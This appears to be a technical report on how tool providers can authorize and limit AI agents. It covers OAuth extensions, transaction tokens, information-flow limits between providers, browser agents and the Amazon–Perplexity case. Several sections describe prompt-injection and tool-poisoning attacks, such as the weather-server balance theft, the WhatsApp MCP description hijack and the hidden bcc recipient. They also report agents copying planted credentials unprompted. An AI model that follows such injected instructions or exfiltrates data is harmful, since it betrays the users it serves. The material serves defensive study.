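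The service checks the conditions on every request, so it can react if the agent moves outside the network or the employee withdraws the delegation. But unlike PAuth, the model has no step that derives a payment from the user's task, so an agent authorized to make payments could still pay a false invoice.

### Transaction tokens

An agent's payment order may pass through a gateway, a fraud check and a ledger inside the bank. Each of these services may need to know which agent sent the order and for which user. A transaction token is a short-lived signed token that carries this information, along with selected details of the request, between services in one organisation.

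Raut (2026), in *Transaction Tokens For Agents*, extends these tokens with information about agents. One of his examples concerns an outside agent that buys shares for a user named Alice. The token's main fields are:

| Field | Content in the example |
|---|---|
| `sub` | Alice, the user |
| `scope` | `trade.stocks` |
| `act` | The outside agent, which acts for Alice |
| `tctx` | The order, with the action (buy), the ticker (MSFT) and the quantity (100) |
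| `agentic_ctx` | The agent now at work, the agent that started the chain, and a hop count of 1, which rises with each new agent |

The outside agent sends an ordinary access token to the company's gateway, which obtains a transaction token that is valid for five minutes. If an internal agent then takes over the work, the company's token service issues a replacement that names the new agent and raises the hop count to 2, but keeps the same user and original agent.

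The token may also include an assurance level, which can fall but never rise as the work passes between agents. If an outside agent with a low level hands a request to an internal agent with a high one, the request keeps the low level, so the outside agent cannot gain trust by going through the internal one. A service could refuse large orders that have a low assurance level.

The token contains the ticker and quantity, but it does not prove that the user chose them. The gateway obtains the token after the agent's request arrives, so those values presumably come from that request. If a prompt injection in an email made the agent order the wrong shares, the internal services would receive a valid token for the wrong order.

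### What providers can use now

| Design | Status |
|---|---|
| Rich authorization requests | Published as a proposed standard in May 2023 |
| Macaroons | Implementations exist, but there is no standard |
| Biscuit | Libraries exist for Rust, Go, Java and Python |
| Agent Identity Protocol | Open-source implementation, tested on one machine |
| PAuth | Research prototype, tested with simulated services |
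| Relationship-based delegation for agents | Research code, tested on synthetic data |
| Transaction tokens | Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) draft, near completion |
| Transaction tokens for agents | Individual draft, expires on 23 November 2026 |

The IETF's OAuth working group supports *Transaction Tokens* (Tulshibagwale, Fletcher and Kasselman, 2026), the base specification for these tokens, and plans to submit it for final review in December 2026. Raut's extension for agents is not a working-group document. There is little evidence that transaction tokens have been deployed. *OAuth Chaining/TxnTok Impl Status* (2026) reports on one implementation, a public demonstration.

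Of these designs, only rich authorization requests are already a published OAuth standard. A bank can use them for payments when the user knows the payee and amount in advance. The bank still has to define its own payment type, and agents have to support it, because the authorization flow in MCP requests scopes instead.

PAuth would need more cooperation between providers. Chase could adopt it alone and check payments with fixed values, but it could not verify a payment equal to a quarter of the Citi balance unless Citi also signed envelopes. Sharma and colleagues suggest that an organisation could put a trusted proxy in front of an existing service. The proxy would check each call and then use an ordinary OAuth token, so the service would not have to change, but anyone who broke into the proxy would gain the full authority of its tokens.

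## Why one provider cannot control data flows between tools

A bank can check the payee and the amount when it authorizes a single payment, but when it lets an agent read an account, it has no similar control over where the balance information goes afterwards. A household might give its assistant an information-flow policy whose only rule is never to email bank data to anyone outside the household.

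Suppose an AI assistant holds the `accounts.read` scope at a bank and the `mail.send` scope at a mail provider. If it reads the user's balance and emails it to a stranger, the bank sees a permitted read and the mail provider sees a permitted send, even though the two calls together leak the balance.

### The same email from two sources

Suppose the user wants to buy a used sofa from a stranger. Here are three ways the task could go:

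| Run | Balance the bank returns | Email to the seller | Source of the $900 | Household's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offer | $1,200 | "I can pay $900 for the sofa." | The user chose the price | Allows it |
| Leak | $900 | "I can pay $900 for the sofa." | Hidden text on the seller's web page told the assistant to offer the whole balance | Forbids it |
| Lookup | $900 | None | No email | Allows it |

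The mail provider receives the same request in the offer and the leak, so blocking the leak would also block the user's genuine offer. The bank receives the same request and returns the same balance in the leak and the lookup, so refusing that request would also stop the assistant from telling the user their own balance.

The general argument needs only a few definitions:

```text
r        a complete run: every instruction, call and reply in one task
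P(r)     1 if the policy allows the run, 0 if it forbids it
v(r)     the part of the run that one provider sees
d(v(r))  that provider's decision: 1 to permit, 0 to block

If v(a) = v(b), then d(v(a)) = d(v(b)).
If also P(a) = 1 and P(b) = 0, the decision is wrong for a or for b.
```

A better detector would not help, because it would receive the same input in both runs. Deciding at random would not help either, because the provider would block both runs equally often. The provider can tell the runs apart only by getting more information, for example by asking the user to confirm the email.

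The argument applies only to runs that look identical to the provider. A mail provider could reasonably hold a message that sends a long list of card transactions to a stranger, because it looks unlike most mail. The argument also does not apply to rules that depend only on what one provider sees, such as a bank's daily payment limit.

### Where the argument comes from

This argument applies ideas from two older papers to tool providers and AI agents, which neither paper discusses.

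Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, defined noninterference. One group of users does not interfere with another if deleting the first group's commands from any run leaves the second group's output unchanged:

```text
output(w, u) = output(w without G's commands, u)
               for every run w and every user u in the second group
```

In the household example, the matching test is whether a different bank balance would have changed what the seller reads. If the bank had returned $700, the leaked offer would have been $700, while the genuine offer would still have been $900. The mail provider cannot apply this test because it does not know what the assistant would have written if the balance had been different.

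*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) examines which policies a monitor can enforce by watching a program's steps and stopping it before a violation. Such a monitor can enforce access control because it can recognise a forbidden operation when the program attempts it. It cannot enforce an information flow policy, because whether information flowed in one run depends partly on what happens in other possible runs. A monitor can still prevent leaks by enforcing a stricter rule. Schneider's example bans sending any message after the program has read a file, which is easy to check but also blocks messages unrelated to the file.

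Schneider's monitor observes every step of the program. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, by Basin, Jugé and colleagues, considers monitors that can observe some actions but not prevent them. The mail provider can neither observe nor prevent the read at the bank.

Classifying complete runs as allowed or forbidden also assumes that each run's record shows where every value came from. Such a record may be hard to obtain when a language model writes the email after reading both the bank's reply and the seller's page.

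### A weather server that reads a bank balance

*Trivial Trojans* (Croce and South, 2025) describes the published attack closest to the household's case, which used a real bank account. Croce and South added fewer than 25 lines of code to an example weather server from Anthropic's documentation. The new code included a tool that posts data to a web address and a prompt template that presented the user's bank balance as useful for budget-conscious weather advice.

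The test ran in Claude Desktop, which also had access to an author's Monzo bank account through a separate MCP server. When the author used the weather template, the agent read the account balance of £1,469.36 and sent it and the user's location to the test address. Monzo received an ordinary read request with a valid token.

The attack required the user to install the malicious server and have a working connection to the bank. The author also approved every confirmation prompt in Claude Desktop, including the one for the final call. The demonstration therefore shows that the attack is possible, but not that it would fool many users. It also shows why a check at the receiving end may be useless, since the attacker ran the server that received the balance.

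### Instructions that cross without the data

Invariant Labs' *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (2025) describes a related attack from April 2025. The agent had access to a trusted WhatsApp server and to an attacker's server that offered a fact-of-the-day tool. After the user approved this harmless tool, the attacker's server changed its description to instructions for the agent to send any WhatsApp message to the attacker's number and append the user's chat history.

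The description of the attacker's tool could influence the agent even if the agent never called the tool. In the test, Cursor showed the user each message before sending it, but the stolen history was so far to the right that the user would have to scroll to see it.

In this attack, the private messages travelled only through WhatsApp, and the second server supplied only the instructions. The WhatsApp server handled both the read and the send, so it could have compared the outgoing message with the chats it had just returned. But it had no access to the attacker's tool description, which was the reason the recipient had changed.

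Invariant Labs then repeated the attack without a malicious server. A message sent to the user's WhatsApp account made the agent leak the user's contacts, although the researchers had to adapt the text and found this version slightly harder.

MCP does not isolate servers from one another by default, according to *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to the protocol. In one of its examples, instructions from one server make the agent add a hidden `bcc` recipient when it uses another server's mail tool. An attacker could use the same method against the household.

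### What the measurements cover

Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Parasites in the Toolchain*, examined 12,230 tools on 1,360 MCP servers and found that 370 of the servers (27.2%) had at least one tool an attacker could use in such a chain. They counted tools that could be misused, not actual attacks. In their example, the final step uses an ordinary tool for sending email.

*Formal Security Analysis of Agent Protocol Composition* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses mathematical models to look for failures that appear only when agent protocols work together. The researchers' software checked 43 security requirements across eight combinations and found ways to violate 30 of them. For two MCP servers used in sequence, it found ways to violate five of seven. These results show what the models permit, not how often attacks succeed. None of the five protocols studied assigns responsibility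 for enforcing rules across protocols.

Data can also end up in the wrong place without an attacker. In *MCPHunt*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) planted fake credentials in files, databases and web pages, then gave five models ordinary tasks that used eight MCP servers. When the task did not require copying a credential, such as writing a summary, the agent still copied one in 11.5% to 41.3% of runs, depending on the model. For GPT-5.4, the rate was 13.5% overall but 66.7% when the task moved content from a web page into local storage.

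These figures suggest that blocking prompt injection would not be enough to enforce the household's rule. They cannot be used to estimate how often an assistant would email a bank balance, because the study did not test email and a copy from one folder to another could count as crossing a boundary.

### What a remedy would require

Each remedy either replaces the household's rule with a stricter one or gives someone a fuller view of the run.

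| Remedy | Data or trust it requires |
|---|---|
| No outside recipients | The user gives the mail provider a list of household addresses |
| Matching the text of emails | The bank gives the mail provider its customers' data, or fingerprints of it |
| Labels passed between providers | Both providers adopt one format and trust the agent platform to preserve the labels |
| One company owns both services | The user trusts one company with both bank and mail data |
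| A shared gateway | The user lets the gateway's operator see both services' data, and the agent has no other route to them |

#### A ban on outside recipients

The mail provider can enforce this ban alone, and the ban would stop the leak to the seller. But it would also stop the genuine offer and every receipt the assistant sends to a supplier. A household might accept that for an assistant that only reminds its members about bills, but not for one that deals with other people.

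A restriction on recipients can also miss other ways for data to leave. Embrace The Red's *Security Advisory* describes an agent that used Anthropic's Slack server, now unmaintained, to post in a private channel. Slack automatically fetches links to create previews, so a prompt-injected agent could put private data in a link and Slack would send it to the attacker's website. A mail provider would have to check for similar features, and it still could not stop the assistant from sending the balance through another service, such as the weather server.

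#### Matching text

The mail provider could search outgoing messages for values the bank had recently returned. This works best for long, distinctive strings such as access keys. A balance of $900 is short and common, so a search for it would flag many unrelated emails. It would also miss paraphrases such as "a little under a thousand" or "everything I have".

In the credential study, Li and colleagues looked for exact copies of at least ten characters, and they acknowledge that this misses paraphrased or encoded data. They had a language model review 150 of the 698 runs in which their software found nothing, and it judged that 8.0% of those 150 disclosed sensitive information, though none reproduced a full credential. This gives some reason to think that exact matching undercounts leaks, although the model's judgement is not a measured error rate.

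Sharing fingerprints instead of balances would not give the bank's customers much privacy. If the bank used an ordinary hash, the mail provider could compute the hash of every plausible balance and see which one matched.

#### Labels and signed provenance

The bank could attach a label that limits the balance to the household. The agent's software would copy the label onto anything the model wrote using the balance, and the mail provider would check the label before sending. *Per-Attack Blocking Hides Catalog Vulnerability* (2026) describes ChainCaps, a similar system in which each value carries a list of permitted destinations, and a result computed from several values may go only where all of them may go. In the leak, the email would inherit the household limit from the balance, so the mail provider would refuse to send it to the seller.

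The household's rule requires proof that nothing in the email came from the bank. A signed envelope like PAuth's cannot provide this, because it proves only where an enclosed value came from, and a hijacked agent could leave out the envelope and type $900 as plain text. The mail provider therefore has to either refuse all unlabelled mail from agents or trust the platform to label everything correctly.

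Labels can also block the genuine offer. If the balance was in the model's context when it wrote the email, cautious software would apply the household limit even though the user chose the price. The platform would have to write the email without showing the model the balance, or ask someone to approve an exception. Systems such as CaMeL and Fides track labels on the agent's side.

*Signed, Sealed, Leaked* (2026) describes an attack in which one server leaves data that a second server adds to its own authorised requests. The proposed defence lets content from one tool reach a later call only with a label attached, so every step between the two providers has to preserve the label.

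The mail provider must also receive the restriction in a form it can check. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, describe a user who allows an agent to send one summary to Alice. If the system turns this into a general permission to send mail, the mail provider can validate the credential correctly and still deliver the summary to someone else.

#### One company with both services

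A company that runs both the bank account and the mailbox could apply the household's rule to its own records, as GitHub could when an agent copied private code into a public repository. The company could distinguish the offer from the leak because the bank returned $1,200 in the first case and $900 in the second.

But suppose the balance is $900 and the user independently decides to offer $900. Unless the company also ran the agent and could see the user's instruction, its records would look the same as in the leak, and it would again have to permit both emails or block both. The company also cannot control data that the agent sends outside its two services.

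#### A shared gateway

A gateway between the agent and all its tools can inspect both the bank's reply and the outgoing email without either provider changing its service. An employer, the agent platform or another company could run it. The simplest rule would adapt Schneider's to ban outside email after any bank read, but that would also block the offer. A more precise rule needs labels and probably the user's instructions.

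The gateway also needs an accurate description of what each tool reads and where it can send data. *Per-Attack Blocking* tested this with 114 tools from four open-source MCP servers. When language models wrote the descriptions, the system blocked 89% of attacks but left 9 of 15 tool collections vulnerable. With expert descriptions, it blocked every attack tested. One wrong description can expose a whole collection, so the average blocking rate overstates the system's safety.

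There is little evidence yet on how well such a check works with live agents. Li and colleagues tested software that blocked tool calls containing the fake credentials, using one model and 39 pairs of runs that moved data from web pages into local storage. Leaks fell from 79.5% to 51.3% of runs, with no clear loss in completed tasks.

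## Agent actions that never pass through OAuth

In the household example, the bank and the mail provider could each check a token issued to the assistant. Many agents act without such a token and instead use a key the user copied from a website, a login already stored in a developer's tools, or the user's own browser session. Some of their actions never reach a provider.

| Route | Credential that reaches the provider | Can the provider tell agent from user? | Limits that remain |
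|---|---|---|---|
| Local MCP server | A key or token stored on the user's computer | Only if the agent has its own credential | Key permissions, account role, rate limits |
| Remote server with a static key | The key | Only if the agent has its own key | Key permissions, rate limits, revocation |
| Shell command | The developer's existing login | Usually not | Account role, rules on the resource |
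| Browser or computer-use agent | The user's session cookie | Sometimes | Bot detection, extra sign-in checks, contract terms |
| Purely local action | None | No, it sees nothing | None |

### Local MCP servers

An MCP client can start a server as a program on the user's own computer and exchange messages with it through standard input and output (stdio), the text channels that programs use to communicate. The client sends no web request to this server, so the server cannot answer with a 401 response that starts the OAuth flow. Under the Model Context Protocol specification, such servers should instead take their credentials from the environment, the settings a program receives when it starts. For the storage provider, the assistant's configuration file might contain:

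```json
{
  "mcpServers": {
    "storage": {
      "command": "storage-mcp-server",
      "env": {"STORAGE_API_KEY": "[the user's key]"}
    }
  }
}
```

The local server attaches this key to its requests to the storage API. The user sees no consent page when the assistant connects, and to the provider the requests look like those from a small script the user wrote. The specification does not prescribe a type of credential, so a careful user could supply a narrow OAuth token, whose scopes and expiry would still apply.

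Limits written into the local server are not provider-side enforcement, even if the storage provider wrote the server, because it runs on the user's machine. An agent that can read files or run commands may find the key in the configuration file and call the API directly.

### Static keys as a policy gap

A static API key is a long random string that users typically generate in their account settings and that often works until someone revokes it. Remote servers also accept these keys. In the survey of public MCP servers described earlier, 29.00% relied on static keys or tokens and 40.55% had no authentication. The survey was based on an internet search, so it could not include local servers. Shell commands and browser sessions are even harder to count, because a provider's logs may not distinguish them from a person's own activity.

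If a provider accepts both OAuth tokens and keys for the same API, its OAuth policy applies only to callers who use OAuth. The storage provider might admit only clients from trusted domains, show a consent page for each one and issue tokens that last an hour. A user who pastes a key into an unknown agent bypasses all three, as well as any conditional access rules the employer has set.

A provider can limit the key itself by letting the user choose its permissions, setting an expiry date, accepting it only from certain network addresses and capping the number of requests. If the user creates one key per agent, the provider can also tell the agents apart and revoke one without disconnecting the rest. But the provider cannot make users do this, and a user in a hurry may reuse a key with full access. Requiring OAuth for sensitive operations would stop agents from performing them with such a key,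 but it would also break existing scripts that run with a key and no user present.

### Commands that use a developer's login

Coding agents often run shell commands. When an agent runs `git push`, the command reads a credential that the developer saved earlier and sends the agent's changes to the code host. Some command-line tools obtain that credential through OAuth, so the request may carry an access token. The agent gets whatever access the tool has, but the developer approved the tool, not the agent, and the provider's records list the tool.

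When an agent uses a developer's login on the developer's computer, the code host receives the same commands the developer would send. An unusual number of requests might suggest an agent, but a developer's own script could produce the same pattern. Only rules that apply to everyone still help, such as requiring a second person to review changes before they enter a project's main branch. A developer can also create a separate account with a narrower role for the agent, so the provider can tell the agent from the developer. This works only if the agent runs where it cannot reach the developer's own login.

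Some commands never contact a provider. A code host can refuse to delete a repository on its servers, but it cannot protect the copy on the developer's disk. Only the operating system's permissions and the agent platform's restrictions apply to that copy.

### Browser agents in the user's session

When a user signs in to a shop's website, the site sets a session cookie, which the browser sends back with every later request. A browser agent clicks links and fills in forms within the same session. Computer-use agents similarly control the whole desktop through screenshots and mouse clicks.

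A session cookie normally has no scopes and gives access to the whole account, so an agent that only needs to compare prices may also be able to place orders, change the delivery address and read the order history. Confirmation pages also offer less protection, because a browser agent may be able to click "Approve" on the bank's own page. The bank therefore needs a confirmation the agent cannot supply, such as one on the user's phone.

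Comet, a browser from the AI company Perplexity, includes an optional agent called the Assistant. According to Mondaq's *Web Scraping Digest*, Comet runs on the user's computer. The Assistant takes screenshots of the pages Comet displays, sends them to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions on where to go next. An online shop that the Assistant visits exchanges traffic only with the user's browser.

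A website can look for signs of automation, such as fast clicks or a data-centre network address. An agent on the user's own computer does not show the second sign, but detection can still work without the agent's cooperation. According to *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026), Amazon began blocking Meta's assistant Muse in September 2026, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from it. Amazon complained that Muse did not identify itself while browsing and appeared to store customers' credentials. Meta had already stated that Muse cannot see passwords or payment methods, which it keeps in secure storage.

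### Amazon's suit against Perplexity

The dispute over Comet concerns what a provider can do when a user wants to use an agent that the provider does not want. In a letter of 31 October 2025, Amazon (2025) said it had repeatedly asked Perplexity to have Comet's agent identify itself and that Perplexity had refused. The letter also cited security tests in which Comet followed a phishing email to a malicious website and asked its user for bank credentials.

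Amazon sued Perplexity on 4 November under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. It alleged that Comet presented itself as Google Chrome, according to PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*. Amazon demanded that Perplexity be transparent about its agent and respect Amazon's right to limit what the agent does in customers' accounts, as quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Amazon sues Perplexity for alleged violations of Computer Fraud & Abuse Act* (2025).

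According to Insurance Journal (2025), Perplexity replied that users' credentials stay on their own devices and that Amazon mainly wanted to show people advertisements. Amazon also had a commercial interest in the outcome because it was developing its own shopping agents.

On 9 March 2026, a district judge granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order pending the outcome of the case, against Perplexity. She found strong evidence that Perplexity's Comet "accesses with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon", as quoted in MediaPost's *Judge Bans Perplexity Shopping Agent From Amazon*. OAuth requires permission from both the user and the service, but an agent using a browser session can proceed with only the user's permission.

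The injunction barred Perplexity from using AI agents in Amazon's protected systems and ordered it to destroy data it had obtained that way, according to eWeek's *Amazon Wins Injunction Against Perplexity Over Comet Browser Access*. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, paused the order before it took effect, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026).

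#### The arguments on appeal

The main question in the appeal was who "accesses" Amazon's computers. Perplexity argued that its own machines never accessed them. Amazon sent pages to the user's browser, and the Assistant then sent screenshots to Perplexity separately. Perplexity compared this to a browser that fills in a saved address. According to Mondaq, Amazon answered that Perplexity's servers told the Assistant how to navigate the shop, so the Assistant's actions were Perplexity's.

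Perplexity also argued that the injunction would let platforms use criminal law to block competing software that their own users had chosen to install, according to PPC Land's *Perplexity fights back Amazon's hacking claim targets regular browser users* (2026).

On 4 August 2026, the Ninth Circuit agreed with Perplexity on access and cancelled the injunction. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) quotes the court's view that the Assistant "is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", so the user who runs it is the one who accesses Amazon. The judges also worried that Amazon's theory could expose ordinary users to criminal liability. EFF, a digital-rights group that filed a brief in the case, called the conclusion legally and technically right.

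The ruling covers only the meaning of "access" in the anti-hacking laws, on the facts then before the court. It leaves open whether Perplexity could be liable on other grounds. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) adds that the court assessed only Amazon's likelihood of success and made no final decision on the claims.

A footnote preserves Amazon's ability to regulate access through its terms of service. The law professor Eric Goldman, in comments published with McCarthy's article, asks whether this leaves the users themselves exposed to claims. He also expects courts to examine how much an agent's maker helps, and to hold the maker responsible above some threshold that nobody has yet defined.

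#### The case after the appeal

Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit on 18 August to rehear the case, according to FindLaw. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court left its ruling in place on 10 September. On 21 September, Amazon filed an amended complaint that accused Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. Constantin says both this complaint and the block on Muse rely on contract law instead of hacking law.

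Perplexity asked the court to dismiss the amended suit. At a hearing on 20 November, the judge indicated that at least one claim, about work done by Perplexity's own employees, might be viable (Eslinger, 2026, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*). By 1 December she had narrowed the suit but allowed the claims about Perplexity's assistant on iPhones and iPads to proceed (Eslinger, 2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*). There is no final ruling yet on Perplexity's liability.

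So far, the appeal has weakened one legal claim against the makers of agents that run on a user's computer. It has not required Amazon to admit any agent, but Amazon can fail to detect them. Its terms of service are contracts with customers, so enforcing them may mean closing the accounts of people who want to shop.

### How an agent can identify itself to a website

Browsers send a user-agent header that names the software making the request. Any program can send any name, so a site cannot rely on the header to identify the software.

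A signature is harder to fake. HTTP Message Signatures (RFC 9421) lets the sender of a web request sign parts of it with a private key. The Internet Engineering Task Force's Web Bot Auth group is adapting this for bots and agents. The company behind an agent publishes the matching public key, and the website uses it to check who sent the request. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent began signing its requests in 2025, and Cloudflare can verify such signatures for the sites it serves. Signing is voluntary, however, and Amazon says the agents in its complaints about Comet and Muse did not identify themselves at all.

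Signing suits agents that run on their maker's servers. A browser or desktop MCP client installed on millions of computers cannot keep a shared private key secret. A valid signature also identifies only the company behind the agent and does not show that the user asked for the purchase.

Agents also have a reason to stay anonymous. Amazon wants them to identify themselves and wants the right to limit them once they do, so an agent that identifies itself may be easier to block than one that disguises itself. Sites that want identification could offer incentives, such as higher rate limits or an official interface for placing orders.

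### Credentials an agent acquires during a task

An agent can also obtain new access partway through a task. Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to rent a cloud server for a test. The agent's token permits it to create the server, but the server may come with its own identity and with permissions the developer never considered. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents*, call this the post-fulfillment activation gap, because checks on an order do not determine what the delivered resource can do.

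In their main example, a task is allowed to spend $20 on one isolated, read-only computing instance. The payment, the scope and the delivery receipt are all valid, but the provider has delivered an administrator credential that can affect outside networks. Spending limits would also miss an agent that is limited to one worker but uses four aliases to enrol four free ones. A refund returns the money but may leave the purchased credential working.

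Zhu and Wang prove that a monitor that sees only transaction records cannot correctly decide whether to allow a resource if identical records can accompany different resources. The mail provider had the same problem with two identical emails to the sofa seller.

Cloud providers already close part of the gap. Amazon's cloud service, AWS, requires one permission to launch a server and another to give it a particular role. Google Cloud requires permission to impersonate a service account, an identity meant for software, before anyone can attach that account to a resource. These checks run on the provider's side, but each covers only its own platform. Zhu and Wang propose a broker that applies one set of limits across providers:

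1. The agent proposes an acquisition. The broker reserves any money or other resource it will consume, then sends the order.
2. The broker holds whatever comes back in quarantine, where the agent cannot use it.
3. A resolver reads the provider's own records to establish what the resource can actually do.
4. A monitor checks the result against the limits for the whole task, including what the agent already holds.
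5. If the resource passes, the agent receives a reference to it but never the credential itself. Each later protected action needs a permit that works only once.

Because the monitor checks everything the agent holds, it can limit combinations. For example, it might allow an agent to read sensitive data or to publish on the web, but not both.

In tests, the system accepted all 20 harmless sequences of events and rejected all 40 unsafe ones. Zhu and Wang also connected it to Docker, software that runs programs in isolated containers. Both harmless cases finished, and none of the 16 unsafe ones caused an unauthorized request to start a container. The researchers prepared these cases in advance and used MCP clients that made scripted calls. The results support the claim that the software follows its own rules, but they do not show how it would perform with a live agent or how often agents get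 too much access.

The safety proofs also rest on the demanding assumptions that every acquisition and every protected action passes through the broker, and that the system recognises when two accounts belong to the same party. A browser agent that can sign up for a free account on an unfamiliar website would break the first assumption. The resolver also needs detailed records from each provider. Zhu and Wang audited 32 units of material from five sources, and no single unit supplied everything the activation decision requires.

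## How API platforms cut back third-party access after abuse

Companies that let outside developers build on their services dealt with misused permissions long before language models could call tools. In the 2010s, Facebook and Google cut back what applications could request. Salesforce and Slack did so in 2025, when many of the applications were AI products.

### Facebook and friends' data

From 2010, a Facebook user who installed an application could use permissions such as `friends_likes` and `friends_location` to give it information about friends who had never used it. Facebook did not show those friends a consent page, although they could opt out in their privacy settings.

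In April 2014, Facebook announced a version of its API without these permissions. An application would see only those friends who also used it, and would need Facebook's approval to request more than basic profile details, an email address and that list of friends. Existing applications could use the old version until 30 April 2015.

Much of the damage happened during that year. Aleksandr Kogan, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, ran a personality test through an existing application that had the old permissions. About 270,000 people installed it. Facebook later estimated that data on up to 87 million people, more than 300 for each installation, had reached the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica. Facebook had already removed the permissions when it learned of the transfer in December 2015, but it could only ask the recipients to delete their copies and accept their written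 assurances. In March 2018, newspapers reported that some of the data had not been deleted.

Facebook then tightened its rules again. Without review, an application could now get only a person's name, profile photo and email address. Facebook also restricted access to groups and events, and said it would end an application's access to a person's data if that person had not used the application for three months. It also investigated older applications, and by September 2019 it had suspended tens of thousands of them, from about 400 developers.

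Some developers kept receiving data despite both rounds of changes. The US Federal Trade Commission alleged in 2019 that Facebook had let selected developers keep access to friends' data after April 2015, some until 2018. In 2020, Facebook disclosed that its three-month cutoff had not always worked, so about 5,000 developers had continued to receive data from people who had stopped using their applications.

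### Google's worm and the restricted Gmail scopes

On 3 May 2017, Gmail users received what looked like an invitation to a shared document. The link led to Google's real consent page, where a third-party application named "Google Docs" asked for permission to read, send and delete email and to manage contacts. If a user approved, the application could send the same invitation to everyone in their address book.

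Google disabled the application and said it had stopped the campaign within about an hour, with fewer than 0.1% of Gmail users affected. Gmail had more than a billion accounts, so that could have been close to a million people. Google then began checking new applications for misleading names and manually reviewing those it considered risky. In July 2017, it added a warning page for applications it had not verified.

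In October 2018, Google announced Project Strobe, an internal review. Google classed the scopes that let an application read a mailbox as restricted, allowed them only for applications such as email clients, backup services and productivity tools, and banned using the data for advertising. An application that sent the data to its own servers also had to pass an outside security assessment at the developer's expense, which Google expected to cost between $15,000 and $75,000 or more. Google has since moved to a tiered assessment scheme.

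Developers who did not apply in early 2019 first lost the ability to add users, then their existing grants. IFTTT, which lets people link applications with simple rules, removed most of its Gmail features instead of rebuilding them to comply. It is hard to tell how much abuse the rules prevented because Google changed its warnings, review and scopes within two years. Reviewers also cannot limit an application to a narrower scope than Google offers, which is one reason Li and colleagues still found many Workspace applications with more access than they needed.

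### Stolen and misdirected access at Salesforce

Companies store customer records in Salesforce, and outside software called connected apps can access those records through OAuth, often with a scope that covers everything the user can see through the API. Before September 2025, an employee could usually authorize a connected app that no administrator had installed.

Attackers exploited this in 2025 by phoning employees and posing as technical support. According to Soliant Consulting's *Salesforce Connected App Security Changes*, they tricked users into connecting malicious applications, such as fake versions of Data Loader, a tool for moving records in bulk. Some victims connected the attacker's copy of the tool by typing a short code into a genuine Salesforce page. This process is the OAuth device flow, which is intended for devices that cannot easily show a sign-in page.

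A separate attack that August required no mistake by the customer. Attackers broke into Salesloft, whose Drift product provides chat agents for sales websites, and stole the tokens that connected Drift to its customers' Salesforce accounts. Between 8 and 18 August, they used the tokens to export records, which they searched for passwords and cloud access keys. Google's security researchers counted more than 700 potentially affected organisations. On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked every active Drift token, and Salesforce removed Drift from its marketplace.

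The restriction that followed addressed only the telephone attacks. Salesforce's *Get ready for changes to connected app usage restrictions* (2025) announced that most users would lose access to connected apps that their organisation had not installed. People who had already authorized an app could keep using it unless it relied on the device flow. According to SearchUnify's *Salesforce Connected App Usage Restrictions Are Coming*, the rollout to existing customers was scheduled for 2 to 17 September, and they could not switch the restriction off.

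Administrators can exempt individual users by granting them a permission. Salesforce Ben's *Salesforce hardens connected apps security amid social engineering attacks* reports that Salesforce advises giving it only to people who need to test apps before installing them. Users with this permission would therefore be attractive targets for attackers who use phone calls to trick people.

The new rule would not have stopped the Drift theft at a company whose administrator had installed Drift. A similar incident in November 2025 confirmed that the rule left this gap. Salesforce noticed unusual activity through applications published by Gainsight, a customer-support software company, and again revoked all of the applications' tokens. Google's researchers knew of more than 200 potentially affected accounts.

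### Vercel and an AI tool's access to Google Workspace

In 2026, attackers used the tokens of an AI agent product made by Context.ai to reach Vercel, a software company that hosts websites and applications. Both companies have confirmed the main facts.

Context.ai's *Security Update* (2026) describes a consumer office suite whose AI agents could act in a user's other applications. Vercel was not a customer, but at least one Vercel employee signed up with a work account and granted "Allow All" permissions. Context.ai adds that Vercel's Google Workspace settings appear to have allowed such broad permissions.

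An intruder entered Context.ai's cloud systems and probably stole some of its users' OAuth tokens. According to Trend Micro, the trouble began with password-stealing malware at Context.ai in about February, a detail that neither company's statement includes. From there, Vercel (2026) gives the sequence:

1. The attacker used the access gained at Context.ai to take over the employee's Google Workspace account.
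2. That account gave the attacker access to the employee's Vercel account.
3. The attacker moved into Vercel's internal systems and read customers' environment variables, the settings in which developers often store keys. Variables that customers had marked as sensitive were not among those exposed.

Context.ai detected the intrusion in March and shut down the affected systems, but it did not learn until April, partly through Vercel, that tokens had probably been stolen. Shutting down the systems would not have cancelled the stolen tokens, because Google decides whether to accept them.

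Vercel published the application's OAuth identifier so that other organisations could check whether their staff had approved it. It also improved the default settings for environment variables and closed the incident on 16 October. Neither statement describes a change to Google's rules or indicates whether Google had reviewed the application.

The attack did not involve prompt injection. An agent product that works across many services can expose all its users in one break-in, as can an MCP proxy that stores upstream tokens.

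### Slack's limits on bulk reading

Slack is a workplace messaging service owned by Salesforce. Its `conversations.history` method returns the messages in a channel, and `conversations.replies` returns the messages in a thread. With the matching scopes, an outside application could copy every conversation its user could read. AI search companies used this access to index customers' messages and documents.

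Slack did not name a breach when it restricted these methods on 29 May 2025. In Slack's *Rate limit changes for non-Marketplace apps* (2025), the company argued that unvetted applications could use them to extract large amounts of sensitive conversation, and that the risk grew as AI systems became more powerful. The new limits depend on how the developer distributes the application:

| Application | Requests per minute | Messages per request |
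|---|---|---|
| Built by a customer for its own use | 50 or more | Up to 1,000 |
| Listed in the Slack Marketplace | No change | No change |
| Sold outside the Marketplace, if new or newly installed | 1 | Up to 15 |

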